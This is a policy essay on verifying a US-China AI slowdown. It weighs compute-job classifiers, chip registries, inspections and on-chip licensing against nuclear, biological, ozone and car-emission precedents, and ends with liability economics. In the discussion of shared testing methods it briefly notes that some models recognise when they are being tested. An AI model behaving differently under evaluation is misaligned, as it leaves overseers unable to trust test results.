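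Inspectors could use a classifier to choose which computing jobs to examine, but even a very accurate one wrongly flags many legitimate jobs if violations are rare.

Suppose that a country's data centres run 10,000 large computing jobs in a year and that 100 of them are prohibited. The classifier flags 95% of prohibited jobs (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of lawful jobs alone (its specificity). It therefore flags 95 of the 100 prohibited jobs and misses 5. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 lawful jobs, which is 495. The inspectors receive a list of 590 flagged jobs, of which only 95, or 16%, are prohibited.

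In general, if *b* is the share of jobs that are prohibited, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the specificity, the share of flagged jobs that are violations is

*s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*)).

The result depends heavily on how rare violations are and on the specificity:

| Prohibited jobs out of 10,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Violations flagged | Lawful jobs flagged | Share of flags that are violations |
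|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 100 | 95% | 99.9% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

No government would accuse a rival of breaking a treaty on evidence that is wrong five times out of six, so inspectors have to check the flagged jobs. If each job takes an inspector two days, the 590 flagged jobs take 1,180 days, or about a year's work for five inspectors. Checking all 10,000 jobs without a classifier would take about 87 inspectors a year.

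The United States or China could afford either number, so in this example human labour can replace the classifier at a modest price. The classifier's main benefit is that it makes inspection less intrusive, because the inspectors never have to open the other 9,410 jobs. If those jobs include weapons research, customers' private data or the design of next year's product, keeping them closed could determine whether a government accepts inspection at all.

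The 95% in this example is an assumption. Ansari reports that researchers have built classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody was trying to deceive them. No one has systematically tested how they perform when someone is. The classifiers also only had to tell AI training from other computing, which is easier than telling prohibited training from permitted training.

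Deception would also change the chance of catching a violator. If the classifier missed 5% of violations by chance, a country running ten prohibited jobs would almost certainly have at least one flagged. But a disguise that works on one job will probably work on the next, so the missed 5% could all belong to the same secret project, possibly the one that matters most. Inspectors would need to examine some unflagged jobs at random and have other sources of information, such as employees.

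### Trade secrets

Whole-lab inspection would give a foreign government access to nearly everything an AI company knows. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets already leak. Employees change jobs and publish research, companies discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and states can bribe staff or break into networks. A country that tried to race ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival, so inspection would change little.

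Inspection would still expose more than spying does. A spy usually gets fragments and risks arrest, while an inspector would have complete, current and well-organised records. The exchange would also be unequal, because the country that is ahead has more to reveal. VOA reported in October that President Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described that lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A proposal to let Chinese inspectors read US companies' internal messages would face strong opposition in Washington, whatever spies have already taken.

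Hardware-enabled mechanisms could reveal much less. In one scheme that Ansari describes, the two sides would agree on a neutral group of computers to run the checks, and inspectors would learn only whether the developer had complied. The difficult technical task would then be building computers that both countries' engineers are willing to trust.

Governments may object to verification over sovereignty as well as privacy. A chip that stops working without a foreign licence gives other countries power over its users, and states that import chips would resent this even if the chip revealed nothing. Some designs would therefore require a majority of governments to approve a licence. Ansari thinks better engineering alone can't settle such disputes. A government that waits eight years for technology to resolve them may still have to negotiate.

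### Hidden sites

Whole-lab inspection relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data to find undeclared data centres, which an inspector in a company's office can't see. AI Frontiers argues that these sources are enough because so few companies make advanced chips and chip production is so hard to hide.

Under this method, officials add up the chips that manufacturers have made, subtract those they can find, and investigate the difference. Small percentage errors are a problem because the totals are so large. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips according to the manufacturers' records, and inspectors can locate 98% of them. Of the 100,000 missing chips, some will have broken down, some will be in storage, and some will have changed hands without proper paperwork. But 100,000 chips would also be enough for six clusters like the one Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

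A registry would narrow the gap by giving every advanced chip a unique identity and tracking it from the factory to its destruction. Ansari rates such a registry as near-term, so it needs engineering and administration but no scientific advance. It would work best for chips made after it started, because officials would have to use invoices and customs data to reconstruct the history of chips already sold.

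China's efforts to make its own AI chips weaken the method further. In November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, as they tried to build a domestic supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. But Chinese companies hold the production records for every AI chip made in China, so the United States would be checking China's compliance against China's own figures unless inspectors also had access to the factories.

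Knowing a chip's location also isn't enough to identify who is using it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. An agreement would have to cover rented chips, and cloud companies in other countries would have to identify their customers.

Satellites and electricity data can show that a large facility exists and is running, and infrared images may reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often relying on it would cause false alarms. These methods also become less useful as developers learn to train models across many smaller sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different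 continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether this approach can reach their scale.

AI Frontiers' claim that a slowdown needs no new technology is strongest for well-known companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which can't easily hide. For secret projects, its plan depends on the same chip tracking and remote monitoring that technical researchers are trying to improve. Most of these improvements need routine measurement and good record-keeping rather than a breakthrough, but they are still technical work that someone has to do before an agreement can rely on these methods.

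The hardware approach has much the same weakness. A meter on a new chip can't track an old chip without one, and a country could stockpile old chips or build its own without meters. Human inspection and on-chip metering both need a reliable list of which chips exist, so it makes sense to start chip accounting early, whichever side is right.

### Refused access

A government can agree to inspections and later lock the inspectors out of its data centres. If it does, the other country knows immediately that something is wrong, even if it does not know what, and can stop honouring its own limits. A secret violation is more dangerous because it lets one side race while the other is still holding back.

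AI Frontiers proposes pressure as a fallback if either country refuses or withdraws access. The other country could restrict exports, sabotage important suppliers or use cyberattacks to disrupt training. These actions might slow AI development, but they could not replace inspection because they would not verify anything. Sabotage between two nuclear powers could also start the kind of conflict the agreement was meant to prevent. The measures are better understood as threats that might discourage a refusal.

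Licences built into chips could in theory stop large training runs without sabotage if a country expelled the inspectors. In one proposal, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, so the international body would only have to stop renewing the licences. But this works only on chips with built-in licensing, which don't yet exist in quantity, and only if their owners can't remove it. It also requires a country to accept beforehand that others may switch off much of its computing power. A government that might one day want to expel inspectors has a strong reason to refuse such chips.

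### Can the details wait?

Some supporters of a treaty argue that the discussion should start with the goal, because governments usually agree on a goal first and work out the rules during negotiations. Two countries negotiating a trade deal, for example, each arrive with industries they want to protect and find out by bargaining which tariffs the other will accept. Governments can even sign a treaty that leaves some rules open and includes a procedure for updating them. On this view, nobody has to decide yet which chips to track or where to set a compute limit. These supporters also think it is too early to say that China or the United States would never accept inspectors, since nobody knows what either would accept in return.

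Supporters of this argument point to the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement as a warning. In 2021 its member states agreed that they urgently needed a binding agreement, but not on what it should achieve. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others cared more about health systems or supply chains. The final text contains few firm commitments and leaves each country in control of its health policy. More technical detail at the start would not have helped, because the governments did not share an aim.

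This argument is a good reason not to delay talks, but a weaker reason to neglect verification research, because it assumes that states will be able to verify and enforce whatever they agree on. If they can't, a shared goal may lead only to promises that neither side believes. Whether the goal is shared also depends on the details. For example, two governments may both want to prevent "unsafe" superintelligence, but each may consider only the other's projects unsafe.

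Negotiations could also make the research more useful. Engineers now have to guess what governments want to keep secret. If Chinese and American negotiators explained which records they would never show each other, engineers would know what a privacy-preserving tool has to hide. They might also learn that both sides would accept human inspectors in some buildings, which would then need no new tool.

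### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have recently agreed on aims before details, though only on modest subjects. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The next exchange was due in November.

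In October, much about the incident channel was still undecided. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to warn each other about, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. These are mostly legal and administrative tasks. Verification matters less here than it would for a slowdown, because a government would know if a cyberattack had shut down a hospital's computers, though perhaps not who or what caused it.

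Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before Trump's November trip to China, Bessent said the US-China dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgment in control and let the two countries share good methods for testing advanced models. Sharing test methods could be a useful first step towards verification. If both countries ran the same test on their own models and got similar results, they would have some basis for later agreeing on a limit. They would also face the problems of unreliable tests and of models that recognise when they are being tested.

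When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

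Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments also have to decide which actions count as major and how much a human must do. New hardware would be little help with this, because a chip meter can count operations but can't show whether an officer weighed a recommendation to attack or approved it in two seconds without reading it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Governments can write such limits and train officers to follow them, but outsiders would find it very hard to check compliance.

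The Shenzhen understanding shows that two rivals can agree on a principle for AI without any means of verifying it. The agreement may still be worth having, because neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake, so each has a reason to comply whatever the other does. But a country could gain a great deal by cheating on an AI slowdown, so the understanding is little evidence of whether governments would accept a slowdown without verification.

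The political conditions for a slowdown look poor. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November restrictions on rented chips, which came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the meeting. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful" with it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

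Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing their governments have announced since September limits how either country develops AI, so there is no slowdown yet to verify with inspectors or chip meters.

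## Were earlier technologies governed before the technical means existed?

Governments have sometimes restricted a dangerous technology before anyone could check compliance, or before companies knew how to comply. In other cases they waited, or restricted only the part they could already monitor. The regulation of nuclear tests, biological weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and car exhaust provides evidence on whether governments have to wait for technical work before they make a rule.

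### The experts at Geneva

By the mid-1950s the public feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and the United States, the Soviet Union and the UK began to discuss a ban. Aircraft can collect debris from a test in the atmosphere, but a deep underground test may produce only a tremor, which monitors have to distinguish from an earthquake.

President Eisenhower wanted technical experts to study monitoring before governments made political decisions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused, because he considered a test ban a political matter and not a scientific one. He soon gave way, and experts from both sides met in Geneva in July and August 1958. As Richards and Zavales explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), the experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. (One kiloton is the energy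 of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.)

Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 monitoring stations worldwide. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British compromise of about 170 stations and ten ships, which the experts thought would identify 90% of events the size of a 5-kiloton test. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like such a test, so inspectors would have to visit the sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban*, an inspection team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time. The experts did not settle who would decide when to send a team.

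In January 1959 the United States told the Soviet delegation that new data from tests in Nevada suggested the monitoring network would reliably identify tests only above 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell from a 5-kiloton explosion, but the actual number turned out to be about zero.

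Richards and Zavales trace the error to several mistaken figures. Romney thought the world had about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year, while the modern figure is about 7,500. He also seems to have used a single formula to relate a tremor's magnitude, *m*, to an explosion's yield in kilotons, *Y*:

*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) × log *Y*

By this formula, a magnitude 4.75 tremor indicated an explosion of about 19 kilotons. Later measurements showed that the relationship depends on the local rock. An explosion of about 10 kilotons produced the same tremor in Nevada, and one of only 2.5 kilotons produced it at the main Soviet test site, so monitors could detect much smaller Soviet tests than they believed. Soviet scientists had challenged the American numbers, and some in the Air Force had doubts, but the work was so secret that the mistake took years to find (Burr and Montford, 2003,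 *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised another difficulty when he calculated that exploding a bomb inside a huge underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought the bomb would look about ten times smaller than it was. An American project to try the method with a small explosion had spent more than its planned $3.2 million by 1965 without starting to build the cavity. Doing this in secret would presumably have been harder still. But in 1959 nobody could rule out a hidden test of this kind, which gave opponents of a ban a new argument.

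The three countries stopped testing while they negotiated. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that this moratorium held for nearly three years, although they had not agreed on any way to verify it. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with its largest series so far. It had clearly been preparing, while the American weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable. A US panel later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the research for the series during the moratorium. The Soviet Union announced the new tests in advance, so better seismographs would not have helped. The United States had failed to see the preparations. A pause in large AI training runs could have the same weakness if researchers kept designing the next model during it.

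### Three inspections or seven

After 1960 the negotiators argued mainly about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The table combines Burr and Montford's account with Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | US demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
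| July 1963 | Dropped, along with the ban on underground tests | None |

The United States made its last offer jointly with Britain on 1 April 1963. The two countries proposed seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations, and described how the inspections would work, according to a history of the US arms control agency held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025).

Better science partly explains why the American figure fell. Project Vela, a US government research programme on detection, found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, compared with earlier estimates of 100. With fewer suspicious events, fewer inspections could give the same assurance.

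The Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argued instead that, since the United States had halved its figure, the old one had never had any foundation, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. This was awkward for the Americans because under Eisenhower they had rejected a quota "based on a purely political decision" and insisted on scientific facts, as a government paper in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, shows.

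A simple calculation shows how much the number mattered. In February 1963 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the director of the CIA that he expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. Intelligence could rule out perhaps half of them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File*. Suppose that 25 events remain, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they always recognise a test site when they visit one. Their chance of catching at least one secret test is then:

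| Secret tests among the 25 events | 3 inspections | 5 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% | 84% |

Even seven inspections would probably have missed a single test, but they would have made a series of tests quite risky. Foster's staff similarly believed that the Soviet Union could get away with one test or a few, but not with a meaningful series. Real inspectors would have used intelligence to choose sites, which would have improved the odds of detecting a test.

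Seven inspections were therefore better than three, but no calculation could show that a 50% chance of being caught was too low to deter Khrushchev. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which compares arms control with AI, describes both inspection figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Foster thought six inspections would be enough, and Kennedy had authorised him to settle for five.

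Khrushchev refused to add even one inspection. He told the British ambassador that inspection was a way to bring spies into the country, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and a treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive ban had enough support in Congress, even with a number of inspections that Moscow would accept.

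When the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The three governments then agreed to ban only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could already detect from outside the testing country with existing technology. The treaty they signed on 5 August therefore contained no verification system.

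### What happened after the rule

The Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

The dispute over verification transformed seismology. Before 1960, US seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government provided it. Some of the money paid for a network of about 125 standard stations around the world, whose records also helped geologists understand how continents move. Better monitoring was one of the Joint Chiefs' conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty, so the research continued after the signing.

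The experts of 1958 had planned to identify explosions by the first movement of the ground, which should be upward everywhere after an explosion and downward in some places after an earthquake, but background vibration often hid this movement. In 1963 seismologists published a much better method, which compares the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, earthquakes produce far stronger surface waves than explosions do. In later measurements in Nevada, they were more than six times as strong on average.

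Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, and that the 170-station network, had it been built, would have done about ten times better. These judgments benefit from hindsight and apply most clearly to tests that nobody tried to muffle. But they suggest that American officials gave up on an underground ban partly because of estimates that were far too pessimistic.

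Obstacles other than seismology also delayed a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, which should otherwise have followed around 1970. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, far above the size that seismologists could by then identify. In this case, the technical work was ready before the comprehensive treaty. A panel called the Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the monitoring system by the time governments adopted the treaty in 1996.

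The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but the treaty has still not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents still argued that countries could cheat, and wanted to keep the option of testing American weapons. Weak science was a real obstacle to a full test ban in 1963, but politics has been the larger one for most of the time since.

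### Inspectors in missile factories

The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors when its leaders changed their minds about secrecy. In 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it agreed to let foreign officers inspect its military exercises, with no right to refuse them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each sent inspectors to check that the other had complied. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, to check what left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

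Most of this work needed little new technology. Inspectors counted missiles, measured them and compared them with declared lists. At the Votkinsk factory they also used an X-ray machine, because a permitted missile made there had a first stage that looked much like that of a banned one. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning how they were built, so the host country put covers over them.

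Tape measures and covers already existed in 1963, so Khrushchev's refusal had little to do with missing tools. This supports AI Frontiers' view that human inspectors could check an AI slowdown. But missiles are large objects that inspectors can count, and neither Washington nor Moscow let the other read its engineers' messages or visit its design offices freely. Inspecting a whole AI lab would therefore go well beyond the precedent. Access was also easy to lose. The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 before they had resumed.

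Nuclear inspections also suggest that the tools for checking AI chips could be simpler than some proposals assume. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency put seals on containers of nuclear material. A seal can't stop anyone from opening the container, but it shows that someone has. Ansari argues for the same standard in AI hardware, which would require engineers to make tampering visible rather than impossible.

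### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the clearest case of states making a rule with no means of checking compliance. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but set up no inspectorate. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them, so the risk of Soviet cheating seemed tolerable.

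The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed.

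Inspection would have been difficult because, as Daley points out, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. He draws on work by political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared biological weapons with missiles in fixed silos, which are easy to see from outside. But Daley also says later talks on verification failed partly for political reasons, including disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. The United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections in 2001.

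The ban ended offensive research in countries that obeyed it, but in the Soviet Union it drove the research further into hiding and may even have made it more attractive, since rivals had stopped. The convention helped make biological weapons disreputable, which probably discouraged some governments, but it could not restrain a government that was willing to lie. A human source revealed far more about the Soviet program than any instrument did. This somewhat supports protecting whistleblowers in AI companies, although Biopreparat ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik left.

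### Ozone and the search for substitutes

Companies once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when manufacturers already had other ways to make spray cans work. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder.

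In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause. Aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would firmly link the loss to chlorine. The protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

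When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, no company was making good substitutes for every use of CFCs on a commercial scale. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it indicated that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Customers had no reason to pay more for a new chemical while CFCs were legal and cheap. The research started again after the protocol gave customers a reason to buy substitutes.

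The Montreal Protocol came before most of the substitutes for CFCs, but it also relied on technical work that followed. It requires governments to review their controls at least every four years with advice from expert panels. Engineers from companies that used CFCs sat on these panels and reported which uses could switch. Some electronics manufacturers, for example, found that they could clean circuit boards with water or avoid cleaning them altogether. In 1990 governments replaced the original 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought the date forward to 1996.

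Governments could make these changes quickly because the protocol lets them vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty. Such a procedure would suit AI compute thresholds, although the European Commission already has a similar power and has been slow to use it.

Checking compliance with the Montreal Protocol was fairly easy. Few companies made CFCs, governments reported production and trade, and scientists could measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. AI development releases no comparable gas that scientists could measure.

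### Car exhaust and the 90% target

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission limits that no production car could then meet, in order to make carmakers develop the technology. This approach is known as technology-forcing. New cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year than 1970 cars did. By the 1976 model year, they also had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides, another cause of smog, than 1971 cars did. Congress chose the 90% figure to protect public health.

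Engineers did have a promising idea, the catalytic converter. It passes hot exhaust over a thin layer of metals such as platinum, which turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. The inventor Eugene Houdry had patented a version in the 1950s, but the lead that refiners added to petrol ruined the catalyst. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore also had to require larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from mid-1974.

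Carmakers asked for more time to meet the standards. The EPA refused in 1972, but a court ordered it to reconsider, and in 1973 it allowed an extra year and set weaker interim limits. These were still strict enough that carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most American cars of the 1975 model year. Congress then postponed the full standards twice more.

| Pollutant | Original deadline for the 90% cut (model year) | When the full standard applied |
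|---|---|---|
| Unburnt fuel | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | From 1994, in stages |

Nitrogen oxides took longest to control because removing them requires different chemistry. A converter can remove all three pollutants only if the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel almost exactly right, and carmakers lacked the sensors and controls for this until the late 1970s.

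The carmakers were therefore partly right about the deadlines, but they would probably not have introduced converters in 1975 without the law. They had reasons to exaggerate the difficulty. In 1969 the US Justice Department settled a case in which it accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. Honda provided a useful outside check on the American companies' claims by showing that a new engine could meet the original 1975 limits without a converter.

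The Clean Air Act forced carmakers to invent a way to cut emissions, but the EPA already knew how to measure them. It could run a car on a dynamometer, a set of indoor rollers that Steinhardt cites in his argument for measurement, and analyse the exhaust. Carmakers could not sell a model until the EPA had certified it. An AI law could demand an equally ambitious cut in dangerous behaviour, but nobody could certify the result without a reliable test. Lawmakers might try to force developers to invent that test too, by forbidding them to release a model until they prove it is safe. Developers would then have a strong reason to fund research on testing, but an equally strong reason to favour tests that their own models pass.

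### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Case | Speed of change | Secrecy | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Slow: the 1958 network would still have been useful decades later | Very high | Three governments at first |
| Missile inspections | Slow: the same factories ran for years | High, but inspectors could count missiles without seeing inside | Two governments |
| Biological weapons | Moderate, then faster with genetic engineering | Very high | Any state with a modern drug industry |
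| CFCs | Slow: the chemicals stayed the same | Low | A few dozen producers and many users |
| Car exhaust | Moderate: models changed but the pollutants did not | Low | A small number of carmakers |
| Frontier AI | Very fast: the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold a year | High | A few companies and two leading states, with more likely to follow |

The most encouraging part of the comparison is the number of actors, since a few companies train frontier models, much as a few companies made CFCs. The most discouraging part is speed. Seismologists had 30 years to improve their instruments, and the explosion from a 5-kiloton bomb stayed the same size throughout. A system for detecting large AI training runs may be obsolete within a few years.

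On secrecy, AI looks more like the test ban than like car exhaust. Daley argues that better monitoring could even worsen this problem. A country that receives records of chip use could apply its own AI systems to them and learn how quickly its rival is working or where it is vulnerable. The rival would then release less data, leaving more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which would make the rival fear spying even more. Khrushchev and the US Senate had a similar argument over the test ban, though it developed more slowly.

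Daley recommends that American and Chinese scientists test monitoring methods together before their governments take firm positions, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for nuclear tests. They would measure both what each method can detect and what it reveals beyond compliance. He wants short testing cycles because two decades would be too long for AI. If American and Soviet seismologists had shared their data freely in 1959, they might well have found Romney's error before it did so much damage, though Khrushchev would still have disliked inspectors.

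Daley also notes that some nuclear agreements worked because both sides accepted that neither could win. If the leader in AI expects a lasting advantage, it has much less reason to accept limits, however good the monitoring is.

The environmental rules still left companies with products to sell. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and carmakers could sell cleaner cars. A rule requiring AI developers to add safeguards would work in much the same way, since a developer that met the standard could still sell its model. A slowdown that limited the size of training runs would offer developers no such replacement, so they would have more reason to oppose it and less reason to pay for the tools that would make it work.

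## Which rules work without detailed technical knowledge?

The US Environmental Protection Agency could enforce the Clean Air Act because it knew how to measure exhaust. AI regulators can't measure danger nearly as well, but some rules take much less technical knowledge to enforce. A court can make a company pay for harm without first telling it how to prevent that harm. A legislature can require a company to publish its safety procedures and follow them, and can protect employees who report violations. Under these rules the company does most of the technical work, and it usually knows its own models better than any official. Officials still need some technical knowledge, though how much varies a lot from rule to rule.

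### Liability

Liability law makes people and companies compensate those they harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety regulation and identifies four considerations that determine which works better. The right-hand column applies them to frontier AI.

| Consideration | What it favours | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability, if companies know more than officials | Developers know their own models best |
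| Whether companies can pay for the harm | Regulation, if the harm could exceed their assets | A catastrophe could bankrupt even a large developer |
| Whether companies will face a lawsuit | Regulation, if they often escape one | Victims may never learn that an AI model was involved |
| Administrative cost | Usually liability, since courts act only after harm | Lawsuits would need expensive expert witnesses |

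Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators know too little about the risk to set the right requirements. Companies take too little care under liability alone because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

A court has to know less under strict liability than under negligence. Strict liability applies even to a careful company, while under negligence a company pays only if the court finds that it took less than reasonable care.

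Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Running extra safety tests and fixing what they find would cost $6 million and reduce the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $20 million to $5 million, so the tests are worth running. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm the model causes, so it will run the tests, because its expected total cost falls from $20 million to $11 million. The court only has to establish that the model caused the harm and how much harm it caused. Under negligence, the court also has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have run those tests. If experts disagree about which tests work, it may have no good answer.

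*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules only by the incentives they create, ignoring legal costs and assuming that people care only about average gains and losses. Under these assumptions, the choice of rule can also affect whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose the release is worth $8 million, all of it to the developer. Under negligence, a developer that has run the tests pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it makes $2 million and releases the model, although society loses $3 million on average. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss itself, so it holds the model back. But if most of a model's benefits go to its users, a developer that must pay for all the harm may hold back a model that does more good than damage.

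Liability also loses force when victims may not sue or the company can't pay. Under strict liability, the developer runs the tests only if

(*P* − *R*) × *q* × *L* ≥ *C*.

*P* is the probability of harm without the tests, *R* is the probability of harm with them, and *q* is the chance that victims sue and win. *L* is the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets, and *C* is the cost of the tests, here $6 million.

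| Developer's assets | Chance that victims sue and win | Average damages avoided by testing | Does the developer run the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 100% | $15 million | Yes |
| $1 billion or more | 50% | $7.5 million | Yes |
| $1 billion or more | 30% | $4.5 million | No |
| $300 million | 100% | $4.5 million | No |

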